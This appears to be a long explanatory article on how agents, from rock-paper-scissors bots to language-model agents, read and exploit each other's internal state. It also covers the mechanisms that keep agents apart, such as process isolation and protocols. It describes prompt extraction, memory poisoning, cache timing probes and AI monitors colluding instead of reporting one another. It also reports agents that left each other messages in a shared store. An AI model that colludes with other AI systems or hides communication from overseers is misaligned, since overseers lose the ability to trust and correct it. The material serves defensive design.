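# Reading another agent's internal state: prediction, exploitation and transparency between AI agents

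## What it means to read another agent's internal state

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a trading program, a game-playing bot, a company or an assistant built on a language model. Agents normally see only each other's behaviour. An agent's internal state is everything inside it that determines what it does next and that others do not see in its behaviour. Software agents' internal states are less reliably hidden than people's. Another program can open a program's instructions, which are text, and can sometimes copy its memory, which is a list of numbers. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act. Inspection means reading any such part of another agent's internal state, with or without permission.

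Computer security studies how one program can gain access to another's internals and how to prevent it. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Critch, Dennis and Russell gave the name open-source game theory to the branch in which agents can read each other's source code, the written instructions of a program, in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). They apply it to software and to companies that read each other's bylaws.

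An agent that predicts a rival's move can exploit that rival. Agents that can inspect each other's programs can also keep agreements that would otherwise fail, though their operators may not want every such agreement. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies collusion, an unwanted kind of agreement in which AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate instead, defeating the purpose of the check.

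### A program that counts its rival's moves

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors by counting how often its rival has made each move and playing whatever beats the most frequent one, breaking ties at random. After ten rounds it has counted 5 rock, 3 paper and 2 scissors, so it will play paper next. A rival who knows this rule and has read the counts can play scissors and win.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses 43 bots from contests that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. One of them, FREQBOT2, plays to beat its opponent's most frequent choice. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) includes a similar bot, which sorts each of a player's moves by whether it repeats the player's previous move, would have beaten it, or would have lost to it. The bot predicts that the player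 will follow the most common of these patterns and plays to beat the predicted move.

In rock-paper-scissors, let the payoff be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The two players' payoffs always add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game. A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. For example, scissors is the best response to paper.

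The counting program loses because its moves follow a pattern. A player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose a player gives each move a probability of one third. The rival then wins, loses and draws with equal probability whatever it plays, for an average payoff of zero, even if it knows the player's probabilities. If both players use this mixture, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Let u(a, b) be the first player's payoff and v(a, b) the second's when the first plays a and the second plays b. The pair (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium if u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) and v(a, b) ≥ v(a, b′) for all alternatives a′ and b′.

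The reference entry *Game Theory* splits equilibrium into two conditions: each player's action is optimal given that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. Inspection bears on the second condition because it can give an agent correct beliefs about a particular rival, even one like the counting program that does not play an equilibrium strategy.

Foresight does not help in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Duclaux and colleagues use the payoffs below, with the row player's listed first.

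| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Against a cooperator, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2; against a defector, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. Defection is therefore the best response to either action, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would do better if both cooperated. Predicting the rival's move, even with certainty, doesn't change a player's best choice. Cooperation can become the best choice when the rival's move depends on what the rival reads. This is the idea behind program equilibrium, where programs can cooperate because each checks the other.

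"Cooperation" means what suits the two players, and it can be bad for everyone else. When Duclaux and colleagues apply the game to AI systems that oversee each other, each system is tempted to defect by reporting the other, and the human overseers want it to do so.

### What a running program holds, and why others cannot normally see it

The counting program is stored on disk as a file of instructions. When a computer runs it, it becomes a process, whose contents change from moment to moment. *Kernel*, a set of lecture notes on operating systems from Harvard's CS 61, compares the program to a recipe and the process to a cake. *The Abstraction*, a textbook chapter, describes what a process keeps in memory: the code; the stack, which tracks which part of the code is running and holds temporary values; and the heap, which holds data that the program requests space for as it runs. In the counting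 program, the rule "beat the most frequent move" is in the code, while the numbers 5, 3 and 2 are in the data.

Memory also holds the number that the program uses to make random choices. Ordinary software usually makes these choices with a generator rather than true chance. The generator is a formula that starts from a number called the seed and turns each stored number into the next. The results look random, but anyone who has the formula and the generator's current state can work out every later draw. The program's runtime state is all the values it holds at a given moment, including the counters and the generator's state.

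The example shows how much knowing the generator's state helps. A rival who keeps playing scissors wins three rounds in a row, and the counters then stand at 5 rock, 3 paper and 5 scissors. Rock and scissors tie, so the program will play paper or rock with equal chance. A reader who has the code and the counters does best with paper, which draws against paper and beats rock, for an average of half a point. A reader who also has the generator's state knows the next move and can win a full point. The equilibrium mixture has the same weakness, since a rival who knows its next draw can win the point, even though knowing its probabilities alone gives no advantage.

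Early computers ran one program at a time, so a program's data needed no protection from other programs. Once several programs shared a machine's memory, as *The Abstraction* recounts, designers had to stop each from reading or, worse, overwriting the others' data. This protection guards against faulty programs as well as malicious ones, because a program that writes in the wrong place by mistake can crash other programs.

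The protection works through addresses. Harvard CS 61 explains that whenever a process uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in a table to find the actual location. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, writes that table and can switch to a different one for each process. A process's table normally has no entry for other processes' private memory, so the process has no address for reaching it. An illegal access stops the process, and the kernel usually kills it. Each entry also has separate flags that set whether ordinary software may use that stretch of memory and whether it may write there.

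Operating systems allow exceptions to this separation. The Linux manual's *process_vm_readv(2)* describes two calls, one that copies data out of another process and one that copies data into it. The same permission check governs both, so a process that is allowed to read another's memory this way is also allowed to change it. According to the manual, the copying is not guaranteed to be atomic, so the other process may change its data while the copy is under way. For example, a process reading the counting program's memory could copy it when the program is only halfway through recording a round.

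The operating system isolates the memory of each process, but several agents can share one process. If a tournament program loads all its players into a single process, the page table does not stop them from reading each other's memory, and some programs have cheated in contests this way.

### The layers of an AI agent

A neural network has kinds of internal state that the counting program lacks. Its weights are the fixed numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. An agent built on a language model also has a context, which is the text the model is currently processing, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools it has used. Many such agents write out reasoning before they act, and some keep notes in files between sessions. The table describes these layers for the counting program and for a language-model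 agent that plays rock-paper-scissors in the same way.

| Layer | In the counting program | In a language-model agent that plays the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The whole rule, including how it breaks ties | The software around the model, which assembles its input and carries out its output |
| Weights | None | Everything the model learned in training; enough, with the code, to run a copy |
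| Runtime state and activations | The counters 5, 3 and 2, and the random generator | The numbers behind this turn's choice, including the probability of each move |
| Context | None beyond the moves it receives | The instructions and the record of the ten rounds |
| Written reasoning | None | Perhaps a sentence noting that rock leads and paper beats it |
| Stored memory files | Counters saved from earlier matches, if it saves them | Notes on how this rival has played before |

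One layer is often useless without another. A reader can't predict the next move from the numbers 5, 3 and 2 alone, because a program that copies its rival's favourite move and plays rock could hold the same numbers. A rival that has the source code may not need the counters, because they record its own moves and it can rebuild them if it has kept track. Reading the memory then helps only if the program carried counts over from an earlier match, or if the reader is a third party who missed some rounds.

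Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) divided the readable state of neural networks further in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*. They trained attackers against agents that play a football video game. At each step, some versions of the attacker received the target's probabilities for its next action and its estimate of how well it was doing. Others received the activations of the network layer from which the target computes both, and others received all of these. Reading the probabilities is the closest to reading "paper" off the counting program. The activations contain more information but are harder to use, since the attacker has to learn what they mean.

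Security researchers use colours to describe levels of access. White-box access means seeing an agent's internals, and black-box access means seeing only its inputs and outputs. Usage is less settled for the levels in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model as white-box, and limited access to activations as grey-box. It puts source code and training data in a separate class called outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as white-box, and uses grey-box for prompts, logs, document stores and records of an agent's actions when the weights are out of reach. A rule that allows agents "grey-box access" to each other could therefore expose activations under one scheme and private instructions under the other, so it is safer for the rule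 to name the layer it covers.

The second kind of grey-box access is probably more common between agents that work side by side. A business that deploys another company's model has the prompts and logs, while the developer keeps the weights.

### Reading, running and writing

Someone with access to the counting program can do three things with it. They can read its state and work out from its rule that it will play paper next. They can simulate it by running a copy with the same counters and seeing what the copy plays. This doesn't require understanding the code, and they can also use the copy to test hypothetical cases, such as what the program would play after two more scissors. Finally, they can write to the state. If they set the counters to 0 rock, 0 paper and 9 scissors, the program plays rock.

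In practice, an observer can have one of these powers without the other. Anyone who can send queries to a language model over the internet can run it without reading any of its internals, and someone with a printout of a program's source code can read it without ever running it.

In the programming talk *Cheating at Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Williams (2014) built a bot in stages that show the differences. The first version runs the rival's move function just before the real round and plays whatever beats the result. This can fail against a rival that draws random numbers, because the trial run uses up a draw and the real move may differ. The second version therefore saves the random generator's state before the trial and restores it afterward. A later version rewrites the rival so that it always plays rock, and no longer needs to predict its move.

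Axelrod, a software library for tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, labels strategies by what they can do to a rival. Axelrod's *Classification of strategies* lists separate labels for inspecting a rival's source, manipulating its source and manipulating its state, and any of the three puts a strategy outside the normal rules. There is no label for running a copy of the rival. The strategy Mind Reader is labelled as inspecting source, although it works by playing the opponent ahead of time to see whether a defection will bring punishment. Another strategy, Mind Controller, replaces the rival's decision rule with one that always cooperates, and then defects. Its inspection label is set to false because it doesn't need to know what the rival would have done, but the programmer commented beside its manipulation label that it "finds out what opponent will do".

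The term "white-box" covers both reading a model's internal state and altering it. In Casper and colleagues' football experiment, the attacker could see the target's internal state but not change it. In a second experiment, with the language model GPT-2, the attacker could also alter the activations.

Letting an agent write to a rival's internal state is much riskier than letting it read that state. A player who suspects that a rival is reading its counters can switch to random play, and the reading loses its value as long as the generator stays hidden. Random play doesn't protect the player if the rival can replace its rule. Permission to read should therefore be separate from permission to write, which it isn't for the pair of Linux calls. Even a reader without write access has some influence, though, because its ordinary moves feed the counters.

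### Inspection and opponent modelling

The counting program watches what its rival does and acts on the pattern, without looking inside the rival. This is a crude form of opponent modelling, which means inferring what is inside another agent from its behaviour. The rival in the example used inspection instead. Both methods produce a prediction, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that calculating a best response requires some estimate of the other agents' policies, which are their rules for choosing actions.

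Different rules can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a second program counts only its rival's last ten moves. After ten rounds its counters also stand at 5, 3 and 2, and unless a tie was broken differently, it has made the same moves as the first program. The two may start to play differently soon afterwards, but until then an observer can only tell them apart by reading the source code.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes two more difficulties. The other agents may be changing their policies, which makes old observations of them out of date. They may also be modelling the observer, who then has to guess what they guess about its own next move, and so on with no natural stopping point. Inspecting an agent eases the first problem only if the reader repeats the inspection after each change.

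*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve language models could reconstruct fixed, hidden programs from their play. There were 75 targets across five games, including poker and a snake game, and the longest ran to more than 400 lines of code. In each of five rounds, a model watched the target play sampled opponents and could write up to five opponents of its own to provoke revealing moves. The score was the percentage by which the reconstruction reduced the gap between a simple starter program's actions and the target's. GPT-5 scored highest at 72%, and the weakest model scored 34%. Custom opponents improved the result in 16 of the 20 pairings of model and game tested, with most of the benefit going to the stronger models. No model reconstructed more than 7 of the 75 targets near-perfectly, whereas access to the source code would have revealed all 75 from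 the start.

A model's ability to infer another agent's internal state can also differ from its ability to use what it is told about that state. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) separately tested GPT-5.4 on following known rules, forming beliefs about an opponent without those rules, and acting on a correct belief supplied at the moment of decision. The model made better choices when given correct beliefs, and it acted on them more reliably than on the beliefs it reported on its own. An agent that is poor at inferring its rivals' internal states may therefore still be good at exploiting them once it is given access to those states.

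## Finding out what one agent can read of another

One agent may be able to read another's internal state when the two share something, such as a process, a machine, a file system, a cache, a published program or a base model. To find out what an agent can read, an investigator can work out where each layer of a rival's internal state is stored or sent and check who else has access. The investigator should also check whether that access includes writing. Game-playing programs are good first cases because their authors often publish the code.

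### Core War: programs in one memory

Core War, a game that D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney released in 1984, puts two or more programs into the memory of a simulated computer. The simulator loads each program at a random location, and the programs take turns running one instruction at a time. A program wins by stopping all the others, usually by making them run an invalid instruction.

Coding Horror's *Core War* describes three broad strategies, each also named after a move in rock-paper-scissors. A scanner, or scissors, searches memory for enemy programs. A bomber, or rock, writes illegal instructions throughout memory except where its own code is. A replicator, or paper, fills memory with copies of itself to make itself harder to kill.

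Only the scanner depends on reading its rivals. It mainly needs to find where they are, since they are loaded at random positions. A bomber can destroy a rival without locating it, so it can use for attacking the instructions that a scanner uses for searching.

The game's programming language, Redcode, later gained instructions for saving values to a private space and loading them back. A program that uses them keeps some of its data out of the shared memory, but its code stays exposed. An inventory of what one program can read of another therefore has to check each layer, such as code and data, separately, even when both programs run in the same memory.

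### The 1999 RoShamBo contest

Core War's designers meant the programs to interfere with each other. Darse Billings did not want interference in the First International RoShamBo Programming Competition, a 1999 rock-paper-scissors contest, but its players still shared a process. Billings (1999) told entrants in *RoShamBo Programming Competition* that each entry was C code he could paste into a single tournament program.

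Officially, a player could read only its own past moves, its opponent's past moves and the number of rounds. Jason Hutchens, one of the entrants, asked whether a program could also identify its opponent, so that it could use what it had learned in an earlier match. Billings answered that opponents were anonymous and that programs should not remember previous matches. The opponent's name would have been valuable because it can lead to other information, such as notes from past games and any code the author has published.

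The same process contained much more than the official inputs. Billings wrote that it was "not in the spirit of the competition" to manipulate the tournament program, tamper with arrays that other players used, or try to crack random(), the function that supplied random numbers. The first two involve writing to something shared, and the third is a way to predict a rival's supposedly random moves.

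Billings announced that Tim Dierks's program, Nostradamus, had reverse-engineered random() and scored 100% against the player that chose its moves at random. Billings named Nostradamus the winner of an unofficial "supermodified" class and kept it out of the official event.

Several features of the contest made the generator vulnerable. Programs that call the same generator in one process draw from a single sequence, so a player that calls it sees part of the sequence directly and can learn more from its rival's moves. The formulas behind standard generators are also usually public. Billings needed reproducible results, so he required any entrant who supplied a separate generator to start it from a fixed seed, which made its draws easier to predict.

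Billings said he might replace random() with a different generator. That would defeat a program written for the old formula, but the players would still share a source of random numbers. Giving each player its own generator, with a secret seed and in a separate process, would also remove the shared sequence. The organiser could still reproduce the results by recording the seeds.

The International Computer Games Association's reference page *Roshambo* lists "less opportunity for cheating" among the advantages of computer play over human play. The example of the program Nostradamus suggests that this advantage depends on how the organiser builds the tournament.

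Most of the contest involved inference from visible moves, which Billings (2000) calls an easily understood form of opponent modelling. The winner, Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder, combined several predictors. According to *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, these included random guessing, frequency counts and searches for matching patterns over six different lengths of history. A program could therefore win the event without reading hidden data, because many of its rivals played in patterns. It needed hidden data to predict the random player, whose past moves gave no clue to its next one.

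### Published code

A rival's code can also be available because its author has posted it. Before the contest, Billings published a sample tournament program with example opponents, and later added the code for the move-counting bot FREQBOT2.

FREQBOT2 keeps its counts in three variables inside its own function. In C, other functions can't refer to these variables by name, but the values are still in the memory of the shared process. An opponent can also rebuild the counts from its own moves.

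The published code also shows how FREQBOT2 breaks ties. Suppose an opponent has played rock five times, paper three times and scissors five times. FREQBOT2 first checks whether rock leads both other moves, then whether paper leads scissors. Neither is true, so it plays rock. A reader of the code can play paper and win every time this position comes up. Against the counting program that breaks ties at random, the same reader would average only half a point.

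However, example opponents are a limited guide to real ones. Hutchens reported that his entry, MegaHAL, scored on average 17.5 times as much as the next best program in his tests against the published examples. According to ICGA, it came third in the actual contest. Reading a published program helps most when the reader knows the rival will run exactly that program.

In a later online tournament with 54 bots, ten players pledged to submit clones of a common program. Eight did, one did not, and the tenth submitted a mimic that played for another team. A pledge to run known code is weak evidence of what an agent will run, which is the problem attestation is meant to solve.

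In the same tournament, another participant simulated the first 160 rounds with eight bots, although the organiser had not published the tournament's code. One entrant even read the C code of Python's lexer, which splits a program's text into words and symbols. The organiser had not expected this. The list should therefore include published code that several agents depend on, including that of the programming language itself, as well as the agents' own code.

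### Axelrod: reading and rewriting a live rival

The RoShamBo players had to search for hidden data, but the Axelrod library gives each strategy its opponent as a live object, the running player itself rather than a list of its moves. Ordinary strategies use this object only to look up past moves, while strategies that break the normal rules do more with it.

Mind Reader uses the object to play trial games against the opponent. Mirror Mind Reader, a variant in Axelrod, calls the opponent's decision function instead of its own and plays the move it returns.

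Other players that inspect these strategies also get misleading results. The library's own inspection functions always return "defect" for Mind Reader, whatever it would play in the match, and always return "cooperate" for Mirror Mind Reader. Access to a rival's object therefore doesn't guarantee a true reading, because the object can contain code that runs only during an inspection.

Axelrod's Mind Warper and Mind Bender strategies, like Mind Controller, replace the opponent's decision function with one that always cooperates, then defect. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, the attacker then gains 3 and the victim loses 1 in every round.

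Protected Mind Reader and Mind Warper ignore any attempt to assign them a new decision function, which stops Mind Controller. This defence fails against Mind Bender because it is part of an object that the attacker can modify. Mind Bender writes directly to the dictionary where Python stores the object's attributes, so the code that blocks ordinary assignments never runs.

The Axelrod library labels Protected Mind Reader as manipulating source code, although the code behind that label only blocks changes to the player itself. Someone who used the labels to exclude strategies would group a player that protects itself with players that take over their rivals. It would be more useful to record whose code a strategy can change.

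Passing players only the lists of past moves is not enough to prevent all this if the players run in the same process. The contest in Williams's talk gave each Python bot only the two players' histories, but Williams's bot found its rival by examining the call stack, which records which function called which, and searching the tournament program's variables for something that looked like another player. It could then call the rival's move function to make it play a test move. When the bot met a copy of itself, each copy ran the other in an endless loop, so Williams added a check that made the bot play at random if a trial was already under way.

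Running each player in a separate process stops these methods because a player can no longer address the memory that holds its rival's object or the tournament's variables. The tournament program has to send each player a message instead, and the organiser chooses its contents. If the message contains only past moves, neither Mind Reader nor Mind Bender has a rival object to work on. If it contains a full copy of the rival, Mind Reader can still run the copy to predict the real player, but Mind Bender can alter only the copy. The organiser also has to deny players the operating system's permission to read other processes, and stop them from reaching each other through files.

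### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model has more places to check, because its state is spread across the model, the software around it, its files and often another company's servers. The table lists the main ones.

| What may be exposed | How another agent might reach it | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A shared conversation or log | The agent's plan, if the text reflects it |
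| System prompt | The agent's own replies, or a readable configuration file | Its instructions and limits |
| Memory files | A shared account, folder or database | Past events, notes and sometimes passwords |
| Prompt cache | Differences in response time on a shared server | Whether someone recently sent a particular text |
| Base model | Public weights, or access to the same model | How the agent would probably respond to a given context |
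| Activations | A direct connection between models | Information that may not appear in the agent's words |

Whether agents can read each other's reasoning depends largely on the software that connects them. Suppose two agents negotiate a price, and one writes in its reasoning that it would accept 80 but will ask for 100. If the software adds everything the agents write to a shared conversation, the other agent reads the 80 before making an offer. If the software passes on only finished messages, the other agent sees only the request for 100. The model is the same in both cases, so an investigator has to check what the software forwards and who can open the logs.

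A system prompt is the text an operator places at the start of a model's context to set its task and rules. The model processes this text together with messages from other agents, and one of those messages can lead it to repeat or paraphrase the prompt. Running the agents in separate processes doesn't prevent this, because the information leaves through the agent's ordinary replies. It is safer to assume that anything in the context could appear in the output, and to leave out secrets the agent doesn't need.

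Memory that lasts between sessions raises the same problem, as well as the older problem of file access. Operating systems generally grant access to files by user account, so two agents that run under one account can usually open each other's notes, even though they run as separate processes. If the notes include a password or an access key, an agent that reads them can act in the other agent's name as well as predict its behavior. An attacker with permission to change the files can also plant false or harmful entries, which is called memory poisoning.

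An agent may also reveal memories to someone who can't open its files. Many agents search their memory for records that resemble the current request and copy them into the model's context. Whoever sends the request therefore influences which records the model sees, and may get the model to include them in its reply. If several users share one memory, a record from one user's session can reach another user this way. Keeping a separate memory for each user limits what such a request can retrieve.

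Caches usually reveal less. A company that runs language models can store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the second reply starts sooner. If customers share the cache, one of them can send a guess at another's prompt and measure the delay. A quick reply suggests that the guess matches something already in the cache. This mostly confirms guesses, so it works better on standard instructions with a few unknown words than on a long private text. Giving each customer a separate cache stops customers from testing each other's prompts this way, but agents that work under one customer's account may still share a cache.

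Two agents that use the same base model have the same weights, even if neither can read any part of the other. One can guess the other's context, submit that guess to the model and see how the model responds. The accuracy of this simulation depends on how good the guess is and also on chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the weights are public, the first agent can also compute the activations that the guessed context would produce. A business that wants its agents to be hard to predict should therefore not rely on the secrecy of a model that its rivals can also use.

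Developers can also connect models so that one passes activations directly to another. The receiving model can use these most easily if both are copies of the same model; otherwise, developers need to train some translation between them. Such a connection can carry more information than a written message, but people monitoring the system can't read it like text. Developers set up this channel deliberately, but it may also pass on information that the sender's operator did not mean to share.

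### Closed agents and open channels

The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach to Axelrod's live objects. It lets agents from different developers work together without sharing their memory, plans or the details of their tools. Each agent publishes an agent card that describes what it can do and how to contact it. Other agents send it tasks and receive messages and results.

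Companies have commercial and security reasons to prefer this arrangement. A business can offer an agent's services without giving away its methods or its customers' data, and it can replace the model behind the agent without asking its partners to change theirs. But a partner can't use the protocol to check how the agent reaches its decisions, and has to judge the agent by its description and results.

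The protocol governs only what agents exchange through it. Two agents that follow it can still read each other's notes if their operator runs them under one account, and an agent can still put its private instructions into a message. An operator who adopts the protocol still needs to check what else the agents share.

Agents can also use a shared place to communicate on purpose. In a 2026 incident involving the AI developer OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, agents left messages for each other in a shared software store. Preventing agents from reading each other's internal state would not have closed that channel, because the agents were sharing the information deliberately. An operator who wants to close it has to control which shared places the agents can write to.

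## Turning what is read into a prediction

An agent that can read a rival's internal state still has to work out what the rival will do next. It can run a copy of the rival, reason about the rival's code or, if the rival is a neural network, decode its activations. If the rival writes out its reasoning, the agent can also look for the plan there, although the text doesn't always match what the rival does.

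### Running a copy

To predict by simulation, a reader copies the rival's code, loads the rival's current state into the copy, gives it the inputs the rival is about to receive, and sees what the copy chooses. The reader needs the state and the inputs as well as the code because the choice depends on all three.

Consider a program that picks its rock-paper-scissors moves with a very small random generator. The generator stores one whole number, x, between 0 and 15. For each move it replaces x with (5x + 3) mod 16, the remainder after dividing 5x + 3 by 16. The program then plays the new x mod 3, where 0 means rock, 1 means paper and 2 means scissors. Suppose x is now 7.

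| Stored x | 5x + 3 | New x | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38 | 6 | 0 (rock) |
| 6 | 33 | 1 | 1 (paper) |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 (scissors) |

A reader who has the code and sees x = 7 knows that the next three moves are 0, 1 and 2, and can win all three rounds. Someone who has only the code knows that x is one of 16 numbers. The next move is rock for six of those numbers, paper for five and scissors for five. The best reply is to play paper every time, which gains an average of one sixteenth of a point per round, compared with a full point for the reader who knows x.

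A reading also fails when it is out of date. Suppose the reader copies x = 7, but the program then generates one more number without the reader noticing, so every forecast is one step behind. Over the generator's full cycle of 16 moves, the reader wins six rounds, loses five and ties five. That is again a gain of one sixteenth of a point per round, so missing a single number removes almost all the benefit of reading the memory. The reader can recover by watching four consecutive moves, because any such sequence occurs at only one point in this generator's cycle. Real generators store much more information, so the reader would usually need many more moves or a fresh copy of the memory.

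Missing inputs are harder to fix. A trading agent may react to a price that the exchange hasn't published yet, and a language-model agent may react to a search result or a message from a third agent. The reader can run the copy on several guesses about the missing input and count how often each action comes up, but this gives only probabilities. The same is true if a language model picks its words partly at random, unless the reader has the random seed. If the copy chooses paper in 70 runs out of 100, the reader can estimate the chance of paper at about 70%.

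Each run takes roughly as much computing as the rival uses to make the same decision. A copy that can send messages or place orders also needs a sandbox, a closed environment in which its actions have no outside effect. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies when simulation is worth the resources it takes. In its example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. She gains $25,000 if the AI cooperates and loses all her savings if it defects. For $7,000, she can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox first and see which it will do.

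The value of the simulation is Alice's average payoff if she decides after seeing the result, minus the best average payoff she can get without seeing it. If the company makes its AI defect 7% of the time, the simulation saves her $100,000 in those cases, so it is worth $7,000, exactly its price. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the value and the cost must be equal in any equilibrium where the simulating player sometimes pays for the simulation and sometimes doesn't. If the simulation were worth more than it cost, Alice would never skip it.

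### When two agents simulate each other

Simulation fails if both agents try it without a limit. A runs B to find out what B will do, but B's code begins by running A, whose code begins by running B, so no copy ever reaches a decision. Williams's tournament bot had this problem when it met a copy of itself.

Limiting how deeply programs simulate each other stops the loop but can make their predictions wrong. Suppose two copies of one program play rock-paper-scissors. At depth 0, the program plays rock without simulating. At any greater depth, it simulates its rival at one level less and plays whatever beats the result, so it plays paper at depth 1, scissors at depth 2 and rock at depth 3. If both copies run at depth 3, each predicts scissors and plays rock. Both predictions are wrong because each copy has accurately simulated a shallower rival than the one it faces. A player that could go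 to depth 4 would win, provided it knew that its rival stopped at 3. Programs can also end the loop by randomly choosing, some of the time, to act without simulating. This method matters mostly for cooperation.

### Reasoning about the code

A reader can sometimes work out what a program will do from its instructions alone. For example, the reader can see that the counting program plays paper whenever rock leads the count. That rule covers every history in which rock leads, while a simulation tests one history at a time. If a program's move depends on its opponent's last 30 moves, there are about 206 trillion possible inputs, far too many to test.

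This method has a limit that no amount of computing can remove. Alan Turing's 1936 work showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If some program H could do this, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so no program can do what we assumed H could.

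Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to nearly every question about behaviour. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute rather than how they are written, then no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, no method can decide for every program whether it ever cooperates. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is less than a hundred lines long, because that concerns its text and can be checked by counting the lines.

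Both theorems concern methods that must work for every program, but a reader usually cares about only one program. The generator above has only 16 states, so a reader can list them all. A tournament organiser can set rules that make programs easier to predict. If the organiser disqualifies any program that takes more than a second to move, running a copy for one second on a given input shows what the program will do with that input. An analysis tool can avoid ever giving a wrong answer if it is allowed to return "don't know", and many program-verification tools work this way.

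In practice, the reader is more likely to run out of time. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its rival will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Reasoning about code is least useful when the other agent is a neural network. A network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and the rule that picks its moves lies in its weights, which may number in the billions. A reader that has the weights can still run a copy. To learn what the network is about to do without running it forward, or to learn why it will do it, the reader has to decode its activations.

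### Reading a plan from activations

The simplest decoder is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a beginner's guide, uses the example of a network with three neurons. A researcher runs many texts about cats through it and averages each neuron's activation, getting 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To test a new text, the researcher can multiply each of its activations by the matching average and add up the results. A text with activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.70, while one with activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08, so the first text is more likely to be about cats.

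Researchers usually fit the numbers to labelled examples instead of taking an average. If g is the list of activations and w_k is the list of fitted numbers for answer k, the probe gives that answer the score w_k · g and predicts the answer with the highest score.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to read the plans of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

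For each square, the researchers asked from which direction the player would next step onto it and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers to each question were up, down, left, right and never. They recorded 3,000 games, labelled every square at every moment with what happened there later in the game, and trained probes to predict those labels. A probe that read one square in one layer had only 160 parameters. In 1,000 further games, these probes did far better than probes given only the board, which is good evidence that the network had already computed the answers and that the probes were not solving the puzzle themselves. Together, the answers for all the squares trace the network's planned route.

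These plans can change. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded forecasts became more accurate as the network did more internal computation. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that didn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. A reader who looks too early may see a plan that the network later drops.

A probe may also find information that the network holds but doesn't use. To rule this out, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's activations by adding the probes' learned weights to them. The edits marked the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as planned. Depending on the layer edited, the network then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 28%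 to 34% of walking trials and 4% to 32% of box trials. The decoded plan therefore helped determine the network's moves.

An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), also combined probes with edits and used hard levels that a player can't solve by taking the nearest gain. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found the plan in particular channels of a Sokoban network, where a reader can see it without a probe.

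People disagree about whether large language models are this easy to read. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers this an important advance but thinks some of the reaction was overblown.

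A trained probe takes almost no compute to run. Most of the effort goes into collecting the training examples, which requires access to the target's activations over many decisions and a record of what the target did next. The reader also has to choose in advance which concepts to look for, and check the probe again whenever the developer retrains the target.

### Translating activations into text

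A probe detects only the properties it was trained to detect. *LatentQA* introduced a more flexible approach, training a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks and tested whether they could uncover what a model had learned to hide.

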